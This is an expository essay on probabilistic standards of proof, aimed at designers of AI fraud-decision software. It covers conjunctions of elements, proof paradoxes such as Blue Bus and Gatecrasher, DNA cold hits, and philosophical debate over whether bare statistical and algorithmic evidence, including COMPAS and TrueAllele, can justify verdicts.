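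This helps a designer, because an instruction to choose the more plausible story doesn't specify what the software should do. But it doesn't settle which stories to compare, and Lazic compares the wrong ones when treating the conjunction problem. For two elements that each have a probability of 0.7, Lazic multiplies the odds, (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.3), and gets 5.4 to 1 for the plaintiff. That figure compares both elements being true (0.49) with both being false (0.09). It omits the 0.42 probability that exactly one is true, in which case the plaintiff should also lose. Including those cases changes the odds to 0.49 to 0.51.

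### The binary method

Lord Hoffmann's rule that the law uses only the values 0 and 1 does no harm when a case depends on a single fact. But when a court decides a case in stages, it can end up basing one finding on another that is weak, because it treats a fact found on the balance of probabilities as certain from then on. English lawyers call this the binary method. If a court finds one fact at 0.6, treats it as certain, and then finds a second at 0.6, it acts as if both were true, though the joint probability is 0.36.

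Mostyn (2014) explained the danger in *Re D (a Child)*, where he had to decide whether a mother had cut off her seriously ill daughter's oxygen in hospital. There were three possibilities: nobody had turned off the supply and a nurse was mistaken, a student nurse had turned it off by accident, or the mother had turned it off deliberately. The local authority's lawyer asked Mostyn to decide first whether anyone had turned it off, and then who.

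For the sake of example, Mostyn put the probability that someone had turned it off at 0.55. If someone had, the probability was 0.6 that it was the student and 0.4 that it was the mother.

| Possibility | Rounding the first finding to certainty | Carrying the doubt forward |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody turned it off | 0 | 0.45 |
| The student did, by accident | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| The mother did, deliberately | 0.40 | 0.22 |

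Rounding would have led to a finding against the student at a true probability of 0.33. If the 0.6 and 0.4 had been swapped, rounding would have led to a finding, also at 0.33, that the mother had tried to kill her child. Mostyn found on the "barest balance" that someone had turned off the supply, but he recorded that his doubts were very real and did not find the case against the mother proved.

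Mostyn and the statistician Ian Hunt later defended this reasoning. Their solution keeps the binary method but applies it only to the final probabilities, working "in parallel, rather than in series". The court in *Re D* didn't need a separate finding about the tap, because the issue was whether the mother had turned it off. Hunt and Mostyn acknowledge that their argument is partly self-vindication.

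### The Court of Appeal's objection

Another family judge, Mr Justice Francis, reasoned similarly in the case of a ten-year-old girl who died of strangulation at home. He put the probability of suicide at about 10%, accident at about 45%, and a deliberate act by someone else at about 45%. Since suicide and accident together came to 55%, he held that the local authority had not proved its case.

The Court of Appeal overturned the decision. In *A (Children)*, usually called *Re A*, King (2018) described the percentages as a "pseudo-mathematical" approach to the burden of proof. King held that a judge should look at the whole picture and ask whether the case for believing that something happened is more compelling than the case for not believing it. A judge may fall back on the burden of proof only if they still cannot decide after a full review. King relied on an earlier judgment by Lord Justice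 Toulson, who wrote that a past event cannot have a 25% chance of having happened, because it either happened or it did not.

Toulson's point is weak. Hunt and Mostyn answer it with the example of a coin that has landed but is covered. The coin is already heads or tails, but a person who hasn't looked should still put the probability of heads at 0.5, because the probability describes what the evidence supports, not any remaining uncertainty in the world.

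King's complaint about the whole picture is much stronger. Medical experts agreed that the girl had suffered another traumatic injury shortly before she died, and one of them found it hard to see how two separate accidents could have happened. Francis made no finding about that injury and gave it no weight in deciding how she died. He added his percentages correctly, but he had left important evidence out of them. Evidence that is twice as probable under one explanation as under the others raises that explanation's probability from 45% to about 62%, so leaving it out can reverse a verdict. An AI that assesses each issue from a separate folder of documents could make the same mistake.

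### Round each finding or carry the doubt forward?

The designer of an AI that decides issue by issue faces the same choice as Mostyn. The software can round each answer to a yes or no before moving on, or it can carry the probabilities forward and apply the threshold once, at the end. The next table compares the two methods for 100 accounts at each of three thresholds, when the two elements are independent and each just meets the threshold. Rounding closes all 100 accounts, while carrying the probabilities forward closes none. Harm is measured in units of one missed finding, using the ratio of harms that each threshold implies.

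| Threshold | Each element | Both elements | False findings if rounding | Missed findings if carrying forward | Harm if rounding | Harm if carrying forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 64 | 36 | 64 | 36 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 36 | 64 | 108 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 15 | 85 | 135 | 85 |

Here, rounding harms innocent account holders. Carrying the probabilities forward shifts the harm to the victims of fraudsters who keep their accounts, but the total harm is lower at every threshold.

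Rounding can hurt the claiming party too. Suppose a buyer says a parcel never came, and the seller owes a refund whether it forgot to send the parcel or the courier lost it. The AI assigns a probability of 0.4 to each explanation and 0.2 to the buyer having received the parcel. Software that tests the explanations one at a time rejects both and refuses the refund, although the buyer is 80% likely to deserve it. The two probabilities can be added because either explanation establishes the same element, that the parcel never arrived. Cheng notes that a plaintiff may not add the probabilities of separate contract and tort claims and demand to win something because one of them is probably good.

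Carrying probabilities forward requires more accurate estimates, because errors compound. If the AI assigns 0.9 to each of two independent elements when the true figure is 0.85, it reports 0.81 for the whole claim instead of 0.72, which changes the verdict if the threshold is 0.75. The operator should therefore test calibration on complete accusations as well as on single issues. It should also check whether the AI rounds probabilities to certainty without being programmed to. For example, a language model that writes "the payments were fraudulent" early in its analysis may treat that as settled when assessing who made them.

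The choice also changes the written reasons. If the platform rounds, it writes that the payments were fraudulent and the holder made them, so the account is closed. The holder cannot tell from this that the first step barely passed, or that the combined doubt about both steps might have kept the account open. If the platform carries the probabilities forward, its reasons can look contradictory, because it may say that each part of an accusation is probably true and then reject the accusation.

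The platform can avoid this by writing its reasons around complete accounts of what happened, as Mostyn did with his three possibilities. It would state that it considered honest payments, fraud by a hacker and fraud by the holder, explain what evidence bears on each, and say whether the last is probable enough to close the account. Its internal record should keep the probability of each possibility so that a reviewer can see where the doubt lay, and these probabilities should add up to 1. An English judge who put those numbers in a judgment would risk reversal under *Re A*, but that ruling concerns how courts find facts and doesn't stop a company from recording how its software reached a decision.

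## Decide whether statistical evidence alone is enough

A platform can combine its probabilities correctly and still assign a 0.95 probability of fraud to a person it knows almost nothing about. Suppose all 100 people in the platform's top group opened their accounts through the same reseller, 95% of whose customers commit fraud, and the platform knows nothing else about them. The estimate is calibrated and exceeds a threshold of 0.9. Many philosophers would still refuse to find against any of these customers, because the figure describes the group and not anything the individual did. Evidence that gives only the frequency of something in a group the person belongs to is called bare statistical evidence.

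### Three proof paradoxes

A proof paradox is a case in which bare statistical evidence makes liability highly probable, yet a verdict based on that evidence alone seems wrong. Three hypothetical cases dominate the debate.

In the Blue Bus case, a bus negligently injures a pedestrian. Nobody knows whose bus it was, but the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses on the route. The case comes from Tribe's 1971 article. In his version, which Harvard's *Blue Bus* reproduces, a blue bus ran the plaintiff off the road, and the defendant operates four-fifths of the blue buses on that route.

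The Gatecrasher case comes from L. Jonathan Cohen. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers issued no tickets, so spectators can't prove they paid, and the organisers sue one of the spectators. In Prisoners, 99 of the 100 prisoners in an exercise yard attack a guard, and no evidence shows which one took no part.

| Case | Probability that the defendant is liable or guilty | Wrong verdicts if the court rules against everyone in the same position |
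|---|---|---|
| Blue Bus | 0.8 | About 20 in every 100 accidents |
| Gatecrasher | 0.501 | 499 of 1,000 spectators |
| Prisoners | 0.99 | 1 of 100 prisoners |

Under the usual numerical thresholds, the first two probabilities meet the civil standard and the third meets the criminal one. Yet Ross's *Recent work on the proof paradox* reports the common view that courts should not rule against defendants on such evidence. One reason is that the rodeo organisers could otherwise sue all 1,000 spectators, win every case, and collect the price of 1,000 seats on top of the 499 they had already sold.

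Legal probabilism may be able to accommodate these cases. Ross points out that a court could keep a numerical standard of proof and add a separate rule that bare statistics are never sufficient. Software could do the same by checking what kind of evidence it has before it compares the probability with the threshold.

### The real bus case

At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, a woman was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when an oncoming bus forced her to turn aside, and she hit a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a franchise to run a bus line on that street. Its timetable had a bus leaving at 12:45 on a half-hour trip that would have taken it along Main Street towards her.

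The trial judge directed a verdict for the company, and the state's highest court agreed. Justice Spalding (1945), in *Smith v. Rapid Transit, Inc*, called the ownership of the bus a matter of conjecture, since private and chartered buses could also use the street. He accepted that the mathematical chances perhaps somewhat favoured the plaintiff, but held that proof requires "actual belief" in the fact. He quoted an earlier ruling that a court can't find that an undescribed car was coloured just because coloured cars outnumber black ones in a given year.

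The opinion does not give 80%, or any other figure, for the company's share of the traffic. The plaintiff may have proved too little, because the court had no evidence of how often private buses used Main Street. In Ross's invented case, Monopoly Bus, one company runs the only regular service on a route, and uncontested camera data show that only 1 in 10,000 passing buses belongs to a private individual. Ruling for that company is much harder to defend.

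In *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes*, Allen and Smiciklas (2022) argue that scholars have relied far too heavily on *Smith*, that American law has no general aversion to statistical proof, and that even bare statistics can support a verdict if reliable. Massachusetts's highest court itself held in 2014 that fingerprint evidence was sufficient for a conviction, while recognising that such evidence is "necessarily probabilistic".

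### Convictions on a DNA match alone

In a "cold hit", police with no suspect compare DNA from a crime scene with a database and find a match. Sometimes nothing else connects that person with the crime. Forensic scientists estimate how likely an unrelated person would be to match by chance, rather than declaring that the sample is the suspect's. In the Irish case *Wilson v DPP* (2017), the expert put this chance at one in a billion. The Irish Supreme Court upheld the conviction, although DNA was the only evidence of identity. Allen and Smiciklas note that some countries allow such convictions and others do not.

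Courts and legal scholars have been more sympathetic to these convictions than philosophers have. A common compromise is to accept bare statistics only when the risk of error is minuscule, which would allow DNA evidence but not the evidence in Blue Bus. However, the risk of error in a cold hit is the chance that a matching person is innocent, whereas the match probability is the chance that an innocent person would match. Treating thetwo as the same is the "prosecutor's fallacy", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains at length. Ross's version of the example blurs them by having the scientist put the chance that the DNA is not the suspect's at 1 in 10 million.

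Suppose the culprit could be the suspect or any of 5 million other people, all equally likely before the match. The odds that the suspect left the sample are then

(1 / 5,000,000) × 10,000,000 = 2 to 1

which is a probability of only about 0.67. With the Irish expert's figure the odds are 200 to 1, or about 0.995. So a cold hit can be weaker than the 95% against the reseller's customers, depending on how many other people could have committed the crime.

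### What ordinary people do with an 80% probability

In 1992, the psychologist Gary Wells tested whether ordinary people share the philosophers' reluctance. *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) reproduces the stories that participants read. Mrs Prob, who is colour-blind, sues the Blue Bus Company because a bus killed her dog. Only the Blue and Grey companies use the road. In one version, an investigator compares the tyre tracks with all ten of each company's buses and finds that they match 80% of Blue's and 20% of Grey's. In another, an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes away logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident, and records show that his entries are right 80% of the time for both colours.

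Participants estimated the probability that Blue was responsible and gave a verdict. Both groups put the probability well above 50%, but most people who had only the statistics refused to find Blue liable. Those who read about the attendant were far more likely to find Blue liable. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, describe this as the difference between an 80% chance that the defendant did it and 80% reliable evidence that the defendant did it.

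Tripp repeated the experiment with 152 students for an undergraduate thesis. The students had to remember a sequence of either two or seven colours while deciding the case. Of the 152, 38 failed a quiz on the meaning of "preponderance of the evidence" and 22 did badly on the memory task, which left 92. These are the results for the versions with an 80% figure.

| Evidence | Colours to remember | Average probability that Blue was responsible | Found Blue liable |
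|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre tracks | 2 | 78.2% | 28.6% |
| Tyre tracks | 7 | 76.4% | 45.5% |
| Weigh attendant | 2 | 66.8% | 45.5% |
| Weigh attendant | 7 | 71.4% | 72.7% |

Compared with students who read about the attendant, those who read about the tyre tracks thought Blue more likely to be responsible, but fewer of them made it pay. The groups in each row were too small to establish this separately. The difference in verdicts was statistically significant only when Tripp also included versions with a figure of 40%. Across all these versions, 44% of the students who read about the attendant made Blue pay, compared with 24% of those who read about the tracks.

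Wells thought that jurors ask whether rejecting the accusation would force them to reject the evidence. Someone who believes that a grey bus killed the dog has to conclude that the attendant made a mistake, but can accept the whole tyre report. Tripp reports that experiments by Niedermeier and colleagues contradicted this explanation. The experiments also ruled out a simple preference for human witnesses, because participants accepted a computer program's conclusion about Blue as readily as a person's. The best-supported explanation was that people hesitate when they can easily imagine the other company's bus killing the dog, but this accounted for only part of the effect.

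The reluctance may extend to indirect evidence in general. In *Seeing is Believing*, Zamir, Ritov and Teichman (2014) ran four experiments that controlled for earlier explanations, and people were still unwilling to impose liability on indirect evidence. They call this an anti-inference bias. *New Evidence About Circumstantial Evidence* reports seven further experiments and notes that people show the same reluctance even when the indirect evidence is more reliable than direct evidence. A designer should expect customers to resent a verdict that rests on group statistics, but the experiments do not show whether that reaction is sound or a mistake about probability.

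### A causal link to the act

Philosophers who think the reluctance is sound have to explain how the attendant's log differs from a share of the traffic. In 1986, Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed that the log has a suitable causal link to what it records. If an attendant logs a blue bus, the bus's colour helped to cause the entry. Blue's share of the traffic would be the same whether or not one of its buses had hit anyone.

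Requiring a causal link between the evidence and the act fits Blue Bus and Gatecrasher, and it seems to allow DNA evidence, because the culprit left the sample. The tyre tracks are harder to explain. The bus that killed the dog made them, so they have a causal link to the act, but participants were still reluctant to rely on them. Either those participants were wrong, or they were looking for something other than a causal link.

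### Sensitivity and incentives

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that a verdict should be sensitive to the truth, meaning that the court would not have reached that verdict if it had been false. If the bus had been grey, the attendant would probably have written "grey", but the traffic figures would still have pointed to Blue.

Ross shows that the sensitivity condition is stricter than it looks, because every false verdict fails it. Suppose several honest and convincing witnesses all happen to be mistaken, and a court believes them. The court seems to have done its job, but its verdict was not sensitive, because the court reached it even though it was false. A rival condition, called safety, depends on how easily the verdict could have been wrong. False verdicts usually fail this condition too, because its defenders normally count whatever actually happened as something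 that could easily have happened.

Enoch and colleagues don't think that courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake. They care about incentives. A spectator has no legal reason to pay at the rodeo if the court will hold everyone in the seats liable. In general, a penalty deters people to the extent that wrongdoing makes it more likely:

deterrent effect = [P(liable if guilty) − P(liable if innocent)] × penalty

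In Gatecrasher, both probabilities are 1, so the deterrent effect is zero. If a witness is right 80% of the time about both guilty and innocent people, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The argument works less well for Blue Bus. Suppose Blue causes 80 of 100 accidents and courts make it pay for all of them. If it trains its drivers and prevents ten accidents, it pays for 90, so it still saves the full cost of every accident it prevents. Its rival, which never pays, has no reason to be careful. Ross adds that defendants can often protect themselves, for example by keeping receipts or tracking their buses by GPS. The argument also doesn't apply to cold-hit DNA, because innocent people have no reason to expect a match regardless of how they behave.

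### Errors that need explaining

Martin Smith would require evidence to give a verdict what he calls normic support, which means that if the verdict turned out to be false, the error would need some special explanation. An article on Oxford University Press's blog illustrates the idea with a company that runs 90% of an area's buses. Someone who relies on that figure alone to conclude that a bus belongs to the company could be wrong just by bad luck, which needs no further explanation. But if a witness identified the bus as the company's and was wrong, there must be some explanation, such as a lie or bad light.

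Normic support has an advantage over sensitivity because it allows a reasonable verdict to turn out false. But a chance DNA match needs no special explanation either, so Smith's test excludes cold-hit convictions, however unlikely a chance match is. Marcello Di Bello worries that the test would also exclude fingerprints, since their errors are equally well understood. A theory that excludes so much forensic evidence needs a stronger defence than its agreement with intuitions about the bus cases.

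### Knowledge and relevant alternatives

Other philosophers think a court should know that a defendant is liable before finding them liable. This seems too strict for civil cases. Sarah Moss argues that people can know probabilities, and that a civil court needs to know only that the defendant is more than 50% likely to be liable. An accurate statistic may not give the court that knowledge, because the court must also rule out certain ways of being wrong, and in many proof paradoxes it cannot.

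Georgi Gardiner similarly defines the standard of proof itself as a requirement that the evidence rule out every relevant alternative, meaning every possibility of error that the court cannot properly ignore. A stricter standard makes more alternatives relevant. In Blue Bus, the obvious alternative is that the bus belonged to another company, and no share of the traffic below 100% rules that out.

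In *Legal Proof and Statistical Conjunctions*, Ross (2021) tests these theories by adding more statistics to a version of Blue Bus with two companies, Blue and Red. Investigators find tyre marks from the bus at the scene, then a hubcap. The probabilities below follow from Ross's figures if a bus's tyres and hubcaps are independent.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio in favour of Blue | Odds for Blue so far | Probability |
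|---|---|---|---|
| Blue runs 75% of the buses and Red 25% | None yet | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| The tyre marks fit 90% of Blue's buses and 5% of Red's | 18 | 54 to 1 | 0.98 |
| The hubcap fits 96% of Blue's buses and 2% of Red's | 48 | 2,592 to 1 | 0.9996 |

Ross finds it hard to accept that the victim in the last case should get no compensation, although all the evidence is statistical. Philosophers who deny that statistics give knowledge usually compare them to a lottery. Someone with one ticket in a million doesn't know that it has lost, however likely that is, and someone who enters three small lotteries is no better placed to know they have lost all three. If bare statistics fail for the same reason, adding more of them shouldn't help. Gardiner could reply that a Red bus with those tyres and that hubcap is too improbable to be relevant. But if low probability can exclude that possibility,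 a large enough share of the traffic should be able to exclude a Red bus too.

Thomson's theory accounts for this example better, because the bus left the marks and lost the hubcap. Both are traces of the accident, which may be why the case feels so different from the original. Tyre tracks also failed to convince Wells's participants, but those tracks had a likelihood ratio of only 4.

Cheng, who would have courts compare the two sides' stories, also tries to keep bare statistics from deciding Blue Bus. Comparing the probabilities of the two stories would favour the pedestrian by 0.8 to 0.2. As Ross describes the theory, Cheng instead compares how probable the evidence is under each story. Blue would run 80% of the buses whichever company was responsible, so the ratio is 1 and the pedestrian doesn't win. This amounts to ignoring the base rate, and a platform that did so would make serious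 errors when searching for rare frauds.

### Stability and fairness

Another proposal is to consider whether new evidence is likely to change the probability much. If an 80% probability comes only from traffic figures, one camera image could move it close to 0 or 1. If investigators have already checked the cameras, the drivers' logs and the repair records, there is less left to find. This explains why a probability based on little evidence is worrying even when it is high, a concern close to the legal scholar Dale Nance's work on missing evidence. But in Prisoners there is no more evidence to find, so the 0.99 is as stable as a probability can be, and that doesn't seem to make convicting a prisoner on it any fairer.

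David Wasserman raised a more direct objection about fairness in 1992. He argued that a court which relies on bare statistics ignores a person's capacity to act differently from their associates, and so demeans their individuality. This objection has more force against a verdict on one spectator at the rodeo than against a verdict on a bus company, which chose how many buses to run. It also gives no clear reason to treat the tyres and hubcaps differently, since those figures describe groups too.

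Alexander Nunn objects that convicting all 100 prisoners would guarantee a wrongful conviction, so convicting even one of them on that evidence denies due process. He concedes that this doesn't apply to Blue Bus, where a court could in principle be right every time. But the two cases differ less in practice, because a court that convicts 100 unrelated defendants, each with a 0.99 probability of guilt, has a 63% chance of convicting at least one innocent person. With 1,000 defendants, the chance is above 99.99%.

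### The case for relying on statistics

In 100 accidents like Blue Bus, a rule against bare statistics would leave about 80 people with nothing from the company that injured them. Krauss (2020) argues in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* that statistical evidence alone should be sufficient for both a criminal conviction and a civil ruling. Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan defend a probabilistic standard of proof and deny that bare statistics create a special paradox for it. Ross argues more narrowly that courts should sometimes rely on bare statistics, because refusing can be an injustice to the person who was harmed.

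Ross's best example is asbestos. Many British workers developed mesothelioma, an often fatal disease, after several employers in turn negligently exposed them to asbestos dust. A popular medical theory held that a single fibre could cause the disease, and nobody could show whose fibre it had been. Under the ordinary rule, every employer would have escaped liability. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords allowed claims against employers who had materially increased the risk. Lord Bingham thought the injustice of denying the victim redress heavily outweighed any injustice to an employer who had broken its duty. The market-share rule in *Sindell* has a similar justification.

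Ruling for the victims also gives employers a reason to protect workers. In some of the cases, employers had not even provided showers for workers covered in dust. If no worker could ever prove who had caused the disease, employers would have had no legal reason to install showers.

In these situations, which Ross calls epistemic gaps, someone has wrongfully caused harm and the court can identify the possible culprits, but no ordinary evidence can single one out. Blue Bus shares these features, so Ross thinks philosophers should reconsider their usual verdict on it. But every employer in the asbestos cases had been negligent towards the worker, whereas a bus company held liable because of its market share may have done nothing wrong, which weakens the comparison.

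A more general challenge is that courts routinely rely on eyewitnesses who may well be wrong more than 1% of the time, the risk of error in Prisoners. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, suggests that the only difference may be how visible the risk is. Everyone can see the risk in a version of Prisoners with a 4% chance of error, but nobody has measured the risk in a conviction based on eyewitness testimony. Shaviro doubts that visibility alone can support a strong moral distinction, but finds the intuition that the cases differ persistent enough to examine more closely.

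Fingerprints raise the same problem. Examiners usually declare a match from experience, without giving odds. Ross observes that it would be strange if a print could convict someone when the expert says "match", but not when the expert presents the same print with an estimate of the chance of coincidence. A platform would be similarly inconsistent if it refused to act on "95% of this group commit fraud" but acted on the label "high-risk customer" from a program that used the same figure.

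A decision-maker who distrusts group statistics still can't safely ignore them when there is other evidence. Suppose Blue runs 80% of the buses and Grey runs the rest, and the weigh-station attendant, who is right 80% of the time, logs a grey bus. The traffic figures give odds of 4 to 1 for Blue and the log gives odds of 4 to 1 against, so the probability that Grey is responsible is 50%. A court that excluded the traffic figures would put it at 80% and find against Grey.

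Ross considers it implausible that bare statistics are always enough for a verdict, because a verdict based on how often people of someone's race or sex commit a crime could reinforce oppression of that group. It could also expose the group's innocent members to a higher risk of wrongful conviction.

### What to do with the reseller's customers

The table applies each position to the 100 accounts from the reseller, with a threshold of 0.9.

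| Position | Close the accounts on the 95% alone? | Evidence that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical standard with no further rule | Yes | Anything that brings the estimate below 0.9 |
| Statistics only at extreme odds | No | A risk of error far below 5% |
| Ross on epistemic gaps | Only if no ordinary evidence can exist and victims would otherwise get nothing | Proof that the platform could investigate individual customers |
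| Causal link (Thomson) | No | A trace of the fraud, such as a payment from a stolen card |
| Sensitivity and incentives (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher) | No | Evidence that would have been different if the customer were honest |
| Normic support (Smith) | No | Evidence that could mislead only for some special reason, such as a forged confession |
| Knowledge (Moss) | No | Evidence that this customer is not one of the honest 5% |
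| Relevant alternatives (Gardiner) | No | Evidence that excludes each realistic innocent explanation |
| Stability | Not yet | The result of the checks most likely to move the estimate |

Refusing to act can do more harm than acting. If a false finding is nine times as bad as a missed one, closing all 100 accounts does 45 units of harm (5 false findings × 9), while leaving them all open does 95. But if all the accounts are closed, the reseller's honest customers can't keep theirs, however they behave.

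The platform can usually avoid this choice by gathering evidence about each person. Suppose it asks all 100 customers for an invoice that matches a recent payment, and 90% of honest customers but only 10% of fraudsters can supply one. On average, 86 people fail the check, of whom 85.5 are fraudsters, a probability of 0.994. The 14 who pass include 9.5 fraudsters, a probability of 0.68, which is too low to close their accounts. Total harm falls from 45 units to 14, not counting the cost of the check. Each honest customer now has a 90% chance of keeping their account, and the platform's reason for each closure includes that customer's failure to supply a matching invoice.

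## Decide which machine predictions count as evidence about the individual

The 95% fraud rate among the reseller's customers is bare statistical evidence because it describes only the group. An AI that analyzes one customer's payments also compares that customer with other people, even though its estimate seems more specific to the individual. It outputs 0.95 because about 95 of every 100 accounts with similar payments turned out to be fraudulent. Anyone who thinks bare statistics can never support a verdict has to decide whether the same objection rules out every AI estimate.

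### Judges generalise too

Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, traces much of the unease about algorithmic judges to the thought that a fact about many people who resemble you is not by itself a fact about you. This thought would trouble people even if the software were fair, transparent and easy to understand. Chiao doesn't share the unease, and argues that accuracy always counts in favour of a way of deciding cases, although other values can outweigh it.

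Chiao compares two bail hearings. In one, the judge defers to a tool that weighs the defendant's age, sex and alleged offence. In the other, the judge considers the same facts along with the defendant's demeanour, criminal record, lack of steady work and drug use. The second judge also relies on generalisations, such as how people with drug problems or no job tend to behave. The tool's generalisations have the advantage of being checked against data, while the judge's come from one person's experience. Even eyewitness evidence depends on a generalisation, that people can usually recognise and remember what they saw.

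So the use of generalisations can't be what makes evidence bare statistics. But the eyewitness's evidence still differs from the reseller figure, because it relies on a generalisation about how well eyewitness reports match events, while the reseller figure only measures how common fraud is.

Insisting on individual evidence can also hurt the person it is supposed to protect. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a prisoner facing execution in Georgia offered statistics showing that people who killed white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than people who killed Black victims. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4, holding that the statistics, even if sound, did not show that any official had discriminated against him personally.

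### Tracking the truth across many cases

The sensitivity condition applies to one verdict at a time. Chiao instead proposes measuring how well a method separates the guilty from the innocent over many cases. By that measure, bare statistics can track the truth well.

Chiao returns to Prisoners, where 99 of the 100 people in a yard attacked a guard. If only those 100 are suspects, the rule "convict everyone who was in the yard" catches all 99 attackers but doesn't clear the one innocent prisoner. Suppose the investigators had also suspected the 9,900 people in the nearby town. The same rule still catches every attacker, and it clears 9,900 of the 9,901 innocent people, or 99.99% (Chiao gives 99%).

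The reseller figure also looks better in a wider population. If the platform closed every account opened through the reseller and no others, it would catch 95 of the 515 fraudsters and clear 480 of the 485 innocent people across all 1,000 accounts. But it would clear none of the reseller's customers. Chiao himself accepts that a rule doesn't become acceptable just by clearing people who were never really under suspicion.

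His better argument compares the results of treating everyone in the same position alike. Convicting all 100 prisoners produces one wrongful conviction, while acquitting them all produces 99 wrongful acquittals. Which is worse depends on how much harm each error does. The threshold formula rests on this reasoning, which works for total harm but leaves out who suffers the harm and whether they could have avoided it.

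Chiao also doubts that relying on statistics would weaken deterrence much, because many people don't know how courts use evidence and many obey the law for moral reasons. This argument is weaker for a payment platform, since professional fraudsters have good reason to learn how it makes decisions.

### Fair burdens

In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen (2021) focuses on who bears the burden of errors. She doesn't think more personalised predictions solve the problem, because an algorithm can use many details about a person and still base its prediction on how other people behaved. In her view, the right to be treated as an individual is a claim to a fair share of the law's burdens and benefits, and wrongdoing by some members of a group doesn't justify imposing extra burdens on the others.

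She therefore sets three conditions for using any fact about a person as a predictor in criminal law. People must be able to control it deliberately. They must be able to find out that officials use it. If it imposes burdens that people cannot avoid, it must bring greater benefits to those same people. These conditions exclude age, race and gender, as well as neighbourhood, income, education and previous contact with the police. They also count against models that find unexpected correlations, which can make harmless behaviour suspicious after the fact.

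Criminals may evade a predictor they know about, but Jorgensen argues that this matters less when the predictor is closely tied to the crime. Someone who stops buying large amounts of ammonium nitrate to avoid suspicion also has less material for a bomb. On the platform, a fraudster can switch resellers and carry on, but can't stop charging stolen cards without giving up that kind of fraud.

Jorgensen considers financial fraud one of the more promising uses for prediction because each offence tends to have many victims, and the suspects are usually well off, so extra scrutiny is little more than a nuisance to them. The platform is a poor fit because some of its customers are small traders, and it closes their accounts instead of just scrutinizing them. Her conditions apply to the state, but a company that can end someone's livelihood has reason to consider them too.

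### Loans, eye scans and child protection

*Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making* (Holm, 2023) extends the objection to decisions about who gets a resource. Holm starts with the philosopher Lara Buchak's example of a phone stolen from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present. Even if men are ten times more likely to steal phones, that doesn't justify believing that Jake took it, so it would be wrong to blame him. Holm argues that allocating a resource is similar, because a bank that refuses a loan judges that the applicant doesn't merit one. The bank therefore needs evidence that justifies believing this, and purely statistical evidence doesn't justify it.

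Holm applies this to software that decides which reports of child mistreatment a county should investigate. Hannah's case scores 3 out of 10, so the software screens it out. But a county can send a social worker without believing that a child is being mistreated. If missing a mistreated child is three times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold should be 0.25, and Hannah should get a visit. The mistake in her case seems to come from the threshold rather than from the use of statistics.

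Another of Holm's examples is software that uses retinal images to decide which diabetic patients should see a specialist. Holm counts its output as purely statistical because the software compares each patient with others whose images look similar. But the disease damages the retina, so the image contains a trace of the patient's own condition. An eye doctor also draws on experience with other patients. A definition that puts this scan in the same category as Prisoners is too broad.

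Enoch and colleagues object that most people would rather their children lived under a legal system that convicted fewer innocent people than under one with philosophically better evidence. Holm partly concedes the point, finding it hard to accept a ban on screening software that is as accurate as human experts. The argument is therefore a reason not to rely on purely statistical evidence, but accuracy and other values can outweigh it. The reason is strongest when a decision condemns someone, as a finding of fraud does.

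### A risk score and a DNA match

Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023) argue in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* that some software produces only bare statistics, while other software can produce evidence about an individual.

One example of the problem is *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin case. Eric Loomis was accused of taking part in a drive-by shooting but admitted only two lesser charges. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, partly because COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, rated him likely to reoffend. Loomis argued that this violated his right to an individualised sentence. Justice Bradley conceded that COMPAS "does not predict the specific likelihood that an individual offender will re-offend", because it compares the person with a similar group. The Wisconsin Supreme Court still upheld the sentence because the judge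 had other information about Loomis.

Schmidt and colleagues worry that a judge may give an apparently objective score too much weight. Pollanen adds that a "high-risk" label often deserves much less confidence than readers assume. Schmidt and colleagues apply Smith's normic test by checking whether an error would need a special explanation. If someone with a high score never reoffends, no special explanation is needed. But suppose a man's mother, who knows him well, reports that he has been taking harder drugs and getting into more trouble for years. If he suddenly stopped, people would look for a reason, such as a religious conversion or a new relationship.

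The mother's forecast also relies on a generalisation about people whose lives are getting worse. Schmidt and colleagues accept that individualised evidence may still be unreliable. They also accept that software could in principle make individualised predictions, so the contrast is between kinds of evidence rather than between people and machines.

Schmidt and colleagues use DNA software as an example of how a machine can avoid the problem. In 2012, police arrested Martell Chubbs for a 1977 murder after his DNA profile in a national database matched a trace from the scene. Nothing else connected him to the crime. A program called TrueAllele calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable if the DNA was his than if it came from an unrelated Black person. Schmidt and colleagues count as possible suspects the roughly 800,000 Black men they estimate lived in California at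 the time, and get a probability above 99.9999999999% that Chubbs was the source.

Smith thinks even a match this strong fails the normic test. Schmidt and colleagues disagree, arguing that the best explanation of the evidence also has normic support. If Chubbs left the DNA, that one fact explains both the trace and the match. The alternative requires an unknown killer and an extraordinary coincidence, so they consider his guilt the better explanation.

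This depends on the software being right. The laboratory that first analysed the sample put the chance of a random match at 1 in 10,000. With 800,000 possible suspects, that gives odds of

(1 / 800,000) × 10,000 = 1 to 80

which is a probability of only about 1.2%. Schmidt and colleagues note the discrepancy but assume for their argument that TrueAllele's figure is correct. They also point out that courts had not forced companies to disclose how such programs work. Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016, so no jury decided whether the match was enough.

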